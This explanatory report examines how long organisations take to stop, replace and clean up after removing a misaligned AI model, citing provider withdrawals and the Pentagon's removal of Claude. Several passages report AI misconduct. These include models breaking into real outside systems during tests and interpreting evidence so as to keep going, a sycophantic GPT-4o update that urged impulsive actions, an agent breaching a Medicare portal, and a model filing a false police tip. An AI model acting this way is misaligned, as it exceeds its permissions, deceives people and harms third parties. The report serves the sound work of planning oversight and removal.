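# How quickly organisations could remove a deployed AI model found to be misaligned

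## What it means to remove a model from an organisation

An AI model is a program that uses a large set of learned numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question or a scanned invoice, into an output, such as an answer, a decision or a command to another program. Companies and public bodies use models to draft letters, sort complaints, write software and approve payments. The provider is the company that develops a model or serves it to customers, and the deploying organisation is the company or public body that uses the model in its own work. To remove a misaligned model, a deploying organisation has to do three jobs that can take very different lengths of time: stop the model, get the work done without it, and correct what it has already done.

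### Misalignment and ordinary faults

A misaligned model pursues or favours outcomes that its developer and users did not intend, and correcting one prompt (the text that instructs the model) or one answer does not fix the problem. Published definitions differ on whether to define misalignment by a model's goals or its behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites several definitions, including Richard Ngo and Adam Bales's, based on goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and Joe Carlsmith's, based on unintended behaviour that stems from a system's objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses behaviour, describing a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. An organisation can observe what a model does but not its goals, so the behavioural definition is the one it can act on.

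Misalignment can arise when developers train a model towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment described in the safety report, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

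Misalignment is a different kind of problem from an ordinary fault, though the symptoms may look alike. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes consistent pursuit of the wrong objective from incoherent failure, where the same request sometimes gives good results and sometimes bad ones, and asking again often solves the problem. If a model misreads one invoice in a hundred at random, a second reading will catch most of the errors. But if it approves doubtful invoices because approval finishes the task sooner, it will approve them again on the second reading.

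Distinguishing misalignment from operational failure takes time, even for a provider. In 2026 Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, found that four of them had broken into real outside systems during security tests that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. On 30 July the company described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently taken the internet for a simulation. It later reran the models from points in the incident records, altering the evidence they saw, and examined their internal activity. It concluded that they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it found no single root cause. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its list of model lifetimes, *Model deprecations*, still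 shows Claude Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst, as active. An organisation using a model may therefore have to decide by itself whether to remove it, while the provider is still selling it.

A newer model from the same provider may share the problem. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Models from different providers are also less independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points on that set and 7 on another, and accurate models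 made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Errors on multiple-choice questions are very different from misaligned behaviour, but the result is a reason to test another provider's model before trusting it.

The organisation also cannot count on a notice period. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before the scheduled shutdown of a generally available model, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. Both periods assume a planned shutdown. Customers had no notice when, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control order forced the company to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abruptly.

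Past outputs also become suspect. Staff can search for wrong dates if they know a model misreads dates, but if it favoured outcomes nobody intended, they may not know what to search for, and any record it influenced may need checking.

### Hosted and self-hosted models

Who can stop a model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers and the organisation reaches it over a network, while a self-hosted model's weights run on computers the organisation controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model, including revoking access and discontinuing the model, and notes that the developer loses all of these options for any copy that someone has downloaded. A provider therefore cannot suddenly withdraw a self-hosted model, but the organisation's own staff have to find and delete each copy to remove it.

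An organisation cannot always tell whether a model is running on its own machines or in the cloud. *OllamaDrama* (2026) explains that Ollama, a tool for running models locally, can also send requests to cloud models. Deleting the local files may therefore not end the organisation's use of a model. Hosted models can also be available through more than one service. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Claude on services with their own retirement dates, so a model retired from one may still be available on another.

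### Six kinds of integration

The simplest kind of deployment is a staff chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, which an employee might use to summarise a long email. Removing the model here mostly means that an administrator disables it and staff pick another, but the assistant is only one way to reach the model. For example, OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept them available through its API, which other programs use to call a model.

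An application with a fixed prompt uses that second route. An online shop's software, for example, might send every customer email to a model with the same instruction to label it as a complaint, a return or a question. Changing the model's name in the code is quick, but the developers have probably adjusted the prompt's wording to suit one model, and the rest of the software expects the label in an exact form.

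Other systems retrieve documents to answer questions, such as an assistant that looks up parental leave in the staff handbook. Many find the relevant pages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The model that produces the embeddings is often separate from the one that writes the answer. If the organisation has to replace the embedding model, it must usually process all its documents again, because embeddings from different models cannot be compared directly.

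An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions. In an accounts department, it might read invoices, compare them with orders and schedule payments. It works through a harness, the code around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory, and it needs access rights to the accounting system and perhaps the bank. Blocking the model leaves those rights in place, along with any scheduled jobs or accounts the agent has created.

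A hospital that wants discharge letters in its own format might use a fine-tuned model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) defines fine-tuning as re-training a base model to perform better at a particular task. The fine-tuned model depends on its base, and OpenAI shuts down both on the same schedule. After a shutdown, the hospital would still have its letters and could train another model on them, though perhaps not with OpenAI, whose self-serve customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

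Finally, the model may be built into a product the organisation bought, such as a helpdesk package that summarises each call with a model the buyer didn't choose. Make, which sells office-automation software, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows still using either of two retiring Claude models would fail after that date. Those customers could see which model they were using and select another, whereas the helpdesk buyer may have to wait for the supplier to replace it.

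Some organisations route all requests from their applications to their models through software called a gateway. One rule in the gateway can block a model for every application that uses it. Chat assistants and purchased products that connect directly to their providers bypass the gateway, so the organisation has to handle them separately.

### The steps of a removal

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for providers that control access to their models, divided the response to a dangerous model into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. For an organisation that deploys a model, the work has six steps: confirm the problem and decide what to do, find every use, cut access, run the fallback, test and install a replacement, and correct past work. The steps overlap, and a careful organisation may cut the most dangerous access before it has confirmed the problem.

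Confirming that a model is misaligned can be slow when evidence is lacking. One of Anthropic's four incidents dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August. Once an organisation decides to remove a model, it first searches billing and access records to find where the model is used. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the password that identifies a calling program. The export covers only the customer's own account, so it misses any model that a software supplier calls from the supplier's account.

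To cut access, staff block the model at the gateway, revoke its keys, delete self-hosted copies and withdraw the agent's rights in other systems. They should save the evidence before they delete anything. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a study of what AI systems leave behind after withdrawal, sets out a decommissioning protocol in which staff archive the outputs, decision logs and data immediately after the withdrawal is authorised. Few organisations seem to have rehearsed any of this. ISACA (2026), an association of IT audit and security professionals, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know and 32% believed they could do it within an hour, though nobody timed them. ISACA also found that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tests regularly.

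The fallback is the other model, simpler software or manual procedure that takes over when the model is switched off. Manual work is the hardest fallback to judge in advance, because people who have relied on a system for years may have lost the skill to work without it. Frimpong counts this loss of skill among the lasting effects of withdrawal.

Choosing a permanent replacement requires an evaluation suite, a stored set of tests that shows whether a model does a particular job well enough. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost. This is sensible for a retirement, but after a finding of misalignment it is risky to treat the old model's answers as the standard, since a replacement with the same bias would score well. Somebody has to write new tests for the behaviour that caused the removal.

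Correcting past work has no natural end point. To look for further incidents like its four, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million of them more closely. An organisation that kept no logs would have to start from the affected records or people instead. Frimpong's main example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after the algorithm was no longer in use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments. Officials' conduct caused much of that harm and delay, so the case shows how long correction can last but gives little indication of how long it would have taken to correct the algorithm's errors alone.

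### Stop time, restoration time and clean-up time

These steps give three measures of time, all starting when the organisation decides to remove the model. Stop time runs until the model no longer acts or answers anywhere in the organisation. Restoration time runs until the affected work continues acceptably without the model, whether with a replacement or a fallback. Clean-up time runs until staff have checked and corrected the model's past outputs, its access rights and any systems derived from it. None of the three includes the time spent confirming the problem.

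An imaginary insurer uses an agent that has settled 60,000 claims. The managers decide at ten in the morning to remove the model, and by eleven the engineers have blocked it at the gateway and revoked its keys, so the stop time is one hour. Claims handlers take over with an older rule-based program and need three weeks to reach an acceptable pace on new claims, which is the restoration time. Six reviewers then recheck the old claims at 40 a day each, which takes 250 working days, or about a year, not counting appeals and repayments.

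A stop time of one hour is accurate only if the engineers found every place the model was in use. If someone discovers two weeks later that the call-centre software contains the same model, the stop time was at least two weeks, and the hour covered only the uses the engineers knew about.

### Direct evidence and analogy

Direct evidence on how long removal takes comes from cases in which organisations lost or gave up an AI model they were using. Cloud switching, the replacement of old computer systems and emergency removals of other technology provide evidence by analogy. These cases are informative about the slow parts of removal, such as finding every copy of something, but the systems involved did not write text or make judgements as an AI model does.

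Even the direct evidence consists largely of proxies, because it comes from removals that misalignment did not cause. Some are scheduled retirements, which providers use to make room for new models. Others follow political bans, such as the one that led the US military to remove Claude in 2026. A planned retirement can overstate the time a removal needs, because a customer with six months' notice has little reason to finish in one month. It can also understate that time, because the provider recommends a successor and nobody has to recheck the old model's work. Bans come closer to the urgency of a removal for misalignment, but they also give no particular reason to suspect the model's past outputs.

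Some providers have withdrawn models because of what they produced. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

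## Withdrawals of AI models by their providers

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

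The US government issued the order because Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, not because of misalignment. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis. But the company complied, and because the order took effect immediately, the case is a good test of how fast a provider can stop a model with no time to prepare.

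Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. At 9:01pm Eastern time Willison could still use the model in Anthropic's chat and coding applications. The script received its last answer just before 9:58pm and an error at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Anthropic probably spent most of that time reading the order, deciding how to comply and preparing the change, since Willison's access went from working to blocked in about a minute. Other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later. *Fable 5 three days down one lasting lesson*, a commentary by the consultancy Twimbit, says all access ended before midnight.

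The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, but Anthropic did not redirect requests to it. Any program that called Fable 5 therefore failed unless its developers had already written code to handle the error. Willison's test requests were too short to show what happened to long agent jobs that were running at the time.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, but companies that resold Fable 5 inside their own products still had to adjust those products, and some took longer than others. GitHub (2026) suspended the model the same day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and pointed users to Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. GitLab, which runs a competing platform for software developers, opened an incident report the next day. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that people who selected Fable 5 in its chat received an error, and that the failed requests caused high error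 rates in the service behind the chat. Users could avoid the problem by manually choosing another model, and error rates fell after GitLab made a fix.

Switching to another model did not always restore the work. According to ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a writer at the technology site had a software-development workflow "stopped in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at that job. Few businesses can have been in this position. Twimbit argues, without giving a count, that most corporate teams had not built anything serious on a model only three days old. The dates make this likely, but they also mean that the June suspension is little guide to the effects of losing a model that a company has relied on for a year. Published support dates would not have helped the affected companies either, because *Claude Fable 5*, the AWS page for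 the model, gives an end of life no sooner than 9 June 2027.

Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

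The service came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to check requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Some users complained of worse performance and refusals to answer basic biology questions. Because the service had changed, a customer who had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July.

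Anthropic also discloses that when the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. An organisation that had removed Opus 4.8 but kept Fable 5 could therefore still receive Opus 4.8's answers. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an organisation that found one misaligned would have to suspect the other.

### OpenAI's rollback of a sycophantic GPT-4o

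The closest case to a withdrawal for misalignment happened in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

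By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release, and the stop time, counted from Sunday's decision, was about two days.

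The case fits the definition of misalignment used here quite well, because OpenAI had not intended the behaviour and a better prompt reduced the problem without eliminating it. The company traced the cause to training, where it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree.

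Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations found no serious problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy, and it released the model because the evaluation and trial results were good. A deploying organisation could easily make the same mistake when it picks a replacement. If it evaluates only accuracy and user satisfaction, a flattering model may score well.

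OpenAI's rollback took a day, while Anthropic's entire withdrawal took less than five hours because Anthropic only had to refuse requests. OpenAI had to move the traffic of a very large service to another version while people were using it, and it said it took the time to keep the service stable. Its users never lost ChatGPT, so acceptable service resumed at about the same moment the problem version stopped. OpenAI also had an ideal fallback, a version of the same model that had been running a few days before. An organisation that has used a misaligned model for two years will seldom have such a fallback, since the provider may have retired the earlier version, or the earlier version may share the fault.

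The rollback changed only future answers. Whatever the model had encouraged people to do between Thursday and Tuesday, they had already read it.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Four months later, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, along with several other older models, without a transition period. Many users objected, some because their workflows depended on the old model and others because they missed its manner. In response, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the next day that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Within a week it was back on the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

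OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the final time on 13 February 2026, having announced the retirement on 29 January. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Both times, the company kept the model available through its API, as it did when it retired GPT-5.1.

OpenAI acknowledged that the people who wanted GPT-4o back preferred its conversational style and warmth. Those qualities are close to the sycophancy that had caused the rollback in April. Employees may likewise resist losing a misaligned model because they like the behaviour that makes it a problem, especially if managers cannot show them specific damage. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in August because it was only retiring a product. A company that has found a model misaligned cannot restore it for a few months to keep staff happy, so it needs to explain why when it cuts access.

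### Measures short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections*, a 2023 guide to responding to dangerous models, appeared before any of these events. O'Brien and colleagues wanted providers to have options between leaving a model alone and shutting it down, and listed five groups of measures: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutdown. Some of these had already been used. OpenAI, for example, had blocked users in Italy and had taken a tool for recognising AI-written text offline because it was inaccurate.

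Providers and governments have since used several of the other options. The June directive was in effect a restriction on users by nationality, which became a full market removal because Anthropic could not tell who its users were. Mythos 5 partially returned under an allowlist, which gave access only to approved customers. OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic's new classifier was a capability restriction. O'Brien and colleagues also proposed a moratorium, under which a withdrawn model stays off the market until an independent review approves its return. Fable 5's 19 days off the market came close to that, although the government that ordered the suspension also approved the return.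 No one used the more drastic options in these cases, such as destroying a model or cutting power to the computers that run it.

Providers can also restrict a model without customers knowing. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company backed away from hidden limits on using the model for AI research after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A customer who unknowingly hits such a limit may mistake it for a fault in the model, or for misalignment.

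Most of these measures suit misuse better than misalignment. Blocking a hostile user doesn't stop a model that favours bad outcomes from doing so for honest customers too. Removing the model's tools, or requiring approval for its actions, is more useful because it limits the damage while the customer prepares a replacement. The allowlist is the most doubtful measure. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep serving customers such as emergency services and energy companies while it cuts off everyone else, but this would leave a misaligned model running where a bad decision would do the most harm. In one of the guide's hypothetical emergencies, a company takes a better course for those customers. It withdraws its model from everyone and gives safety-critical customers priority in moving to less capable systems or human operators. That works only if the fallback already exists,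 so the guide recommends that providers write such plans into their contracts.

The guide also predicts that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more software came to depend on it. There are too few cases so far to judge this. OpenAI's retreat in August 2025 fits the prediction, but it involved a product decision rather than a danger. Anthropic's suspension was fast because the law required it, so it shows what a provider can do in an evening but is weak evidence of what one would choose to do.

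### Delays in telling those affected

An organisation must know about an incident before it can decide to remove a model because of it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to alert governments and industry partners immediately once they identify a serious risk, and to notify customers. Disclosure in two cases from 2026 fell far short of this advice.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was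 marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

In the Philadelphia complaint, Anthropic apparently took part of those two months to notice what its model had done and the rest to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a firm deadline for notification would shorten the second. Neither the police nor the Australian government was a customer affected by a withdrawal, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how long a deploying organisation would wait to be warned. A provider has a stronger commercial reason to warn its customers, but also a stronger reason to be sure before it does.

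A provider's delay in passing on a warning does not lengthen stop time, but it can greatly lengthen clean-up time. If an agent approves 500 invoices a day and its provider takes 60 days to pass on a warning, the company has another 30,000 approvals to check. Anthropic's customers had no such delay in the June suspension, because the error message linked to Anthropic's statement.

### Copies that a provider cannot recall

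Anthropic and OpenAI could take these steps only because they controlled the computers that ran the models. A provider has no such control over a self-hosted model, which anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and freely available software can run without contacting its developer.

The developer of an open-source model can take the files off its website, publish a warning or release a corrected version, but none of this affects copies that are already running, and the developer often does not know who has them. People also compress models, fine-tune them and share the results under new names, so a warning about the original may never reach the user of a derivative. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their guide because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for such models. In one of their scenarios, somebody leaks a company's weights, and attackers use the leaked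 model to defeat the safeguards of a competitor's hosted model. The competitor can withdraw its own model but not the leaked one, so it can only obtain a copy of the leaked model and train its defences against it.

Closed networks, which have no connection to the internet, create a similar problem even when the provider knows who has the model. Some government agencies keep sensitive work on such networks. The US military is one of them, and its phase-out of Claude has taken far longer than an evening. A provider outside the network cannot monitor requests to the model or switch it off remotely, so it has to ask the people inside to do so.

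When a customer runs downloaded weights on rented machines, the cloud company that owns the machines could shut them down if it knew what was on them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree procedures in advance with cloud companies and with any partner that holds their weights. An organisation that deletes a copy from its own hardware also has to delete the backups and make sure that no automatic process downloads the model again.

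## The US military's removal of Claude in 2026

The best-documented removal of an AI model from a large organisation took about seven months. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department, which had built Claude into its intelligence and targeting work, was still removing it in September. The order followed a contract dispute, and neither side suggested that Claude was misaligned.

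### The dispute and the order

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and argued that existing rules already prohibited what Anthropic feared (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). It also refused to let a supplier insert itself into the chain of command. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*).

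When the talks failed, Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, according to *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step the government had previously taken only against foreign suppliers. The formal designation followed in the first week of March.

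The military had no substitute in place because Claude was the only model available on its classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Claude was available there through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir, while models from OpenAI, Google and xAI ran only on unclassified systems. Claude's most important use was inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, where it mainly summarised large numbers of intelligence reports and searched them for patterns. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent, and could not fire a weapon.

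### The timeline

On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave senior leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. The Hill gives the deadline as 2 September. Davies wanted officials to begin with systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). But Davies also offered exemptions for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative. The systems due to be cleared first were therefore also the most likely to qualify for a delay. A company's plan for removing a misaligned model could easily have the same problem.

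Tests of replacements had begun a few days earlier. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that 25 "power users", people who already used the department's AI tools heavily, in five military commands around the world tried models from OpenAI and Google. They worked on a platform separate from Maven. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and the testers got better results when they used different prompts for each model. The official who described the tests gave no scores, so it is unclear how close the replacements came to Claude.

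The transition started slowly. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). In late May, almost three months after the order, the military was still relying heavily on Claude in Maven.

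Some units even seem to have adopted new Anthropic models in the meantime. Parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, lost access to Claude Mythos 5 in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic had released the model that same month.

On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain whether the figure referred to systems, users or requests. The Pentagon then told the BBC that it had stopped using Claude. The BBC reported this on 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order and 33 days after the deadline.

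The stop time was therefore 220 days, and the restoration time was about the same, because the Pentagon mostly kept Claude running until a replacement was ready. An organisation that believed its model was misaligned would want to switch it off before a replacement was ready and accept worse service in the meantime.

### The forecasts made in March

Early predictions differed widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, Air Force Times reported. Another contractor expected recertification to take months.

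The outcome fell between the two estimates. Palantir's side may have been right about the installation, but that was only a small part of the work. Saunders's figure was too high for the removal as a whole, perhaps because Palantir kept Maven and changed the model inside it, so the military did not have to certify an entirely new platform. Pressure from the defense secretary, which an ordinary software change at the Pentagon does not have, probably helped too.

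The official deadline was the most accurate forecast, with an overrun of about 18%. But the deadline also influenced how long the work took, because people plan around deadlines. If Hegseth had allowed three months, the Pentagon might have finished sooner or granted more exemptions.

### What took the time

Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took many months. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, but the military could not use them there until they had passed these reviews. A private company has fewer approvals to obtain, though banks and hospitals have a similar problem.

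Staff then had to remove Claude from each integration separately. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Any removal would require some of this work, but it takes longer when prompts and agents have been written for one model.

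People also had to learn the new models, and those with the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which prompts work badly and which answers need checking. Kahn worried that operators would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement made different ones, which would slightly raise the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Nobody has published error rates from the changeover, so the concern is plausible but unconfirmed.

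Many staff did not want to remove Claude. One IT contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The new workflows added to the removal work, and a ban on new uses from the first day might have prevented this. Where Claude had already been removed, some people went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. An official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over the matter.

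Senior officials described a smoother change. The official responsible for describing the tests said in May that users had resisted other models less than expected. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as a success. Most of the contractors and staff who complained in March had not yet used the replacements for long, so both accounts could have been accurate when they were given.

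Relying on a single model slowed all of this. Michael called that reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the Pentagon would have had the same problem if its only supplier had fallen behind technically. With a second model already approved on the classified networks, its security reviews would have been finished before the order came, and at least some users would have known how to use it.

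### The conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Maven was still using Claude in the week before the Pentagon announced the end of its use. The difference matters when using this case to estimate how quickly a model can be removed, because Maven was the deepest integration and the one the military most needed to keep running.

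If Michael was right, Maven moved off Claude between late May, when The Star reported that it still relied on the model, and the middle of the summer. That would be three to five months, which is fairly quick for a heavily used system in wartime. If the BBC's sources were right, Maven took about seven months and was among the last systems to change.

The two accounts may describe different things. Palantir could have moved Maven's main functions to other models early on and left Claude running in a few workflows. An official might reasonably say that Maven had moved, but a user would not. No public evidence settles the matter, but if even one workflow still used Claude, the longer stop time is the right one. An organisation can avoid such disputes by checking its request logs for calls to the old model instead of relying on managers' reports that a system has moved.

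### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies under the same order moved much faster where they used Claude lightly. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, stopped shortly after the Friday announcement. It was still testing Claude for summarising and drafting, so it expected no effect on its work. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products to write code. Within days, a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved "easily" to tools from OpenAI and Google (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). A coding assistant is simple to replace because the code it has written continues to run, but after a finding of misalignment that code would need checking.

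The State Department is the most useful comparison, because thousands of its employees used StateChat, an internal chatbot for drafting, translation and summaries. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that by 3 March the department was switching StateChat from Claude to an OpenAI model. Like Maven, StateChat ran on Palantir's software, but the department had designed it to work with several models. Employees who had built customised versions on Claude had until 6 March to move them.

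The quick switch left StateChat users with a less up-to-date model. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-4.1, had training data only up to May 2024, whereas the Claude version's reached June 2025. Diplomats asking about recent events would have noticed the difference. A company that switches within days may likewise have to fall back on whichever model it has already approved until it has tested a better one.

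The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cut off its staff's access to Claude within a day but had no plan yet for removing it from applications that depended on it. HHS had given Claude to all its staff in December, and on the day of the order it told them that it was disabling access. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* adds that the department preserved users' history. For the applications, HHS told its divisions the following Monday to identify their dependencies and possible alternatives, and to change nothing until formal guidance arrived.

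NASA had two chatbots based on Claude, one a pilot and the other still planned, and said only that it would meet a six-month limit. On 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order (Fortune, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the government, had withdrawn Anthropic's products from its platforms on the first day. After the ruling, GSA said it was restoring them, and by 6 April federal workers were learning that they could log in again, according to *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026). Neither NASA nor HHS ever had to show how long the harder part of the removal would take, so the civilian record consists almost entirely of the easy removals.

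Agencies also had incomplete lists of the AI they were using. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite its 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity tool from a company called Andesite AI, which reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The inventory named the model, but an agency that recorded only the supplier would have missed it.

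### Military contractors

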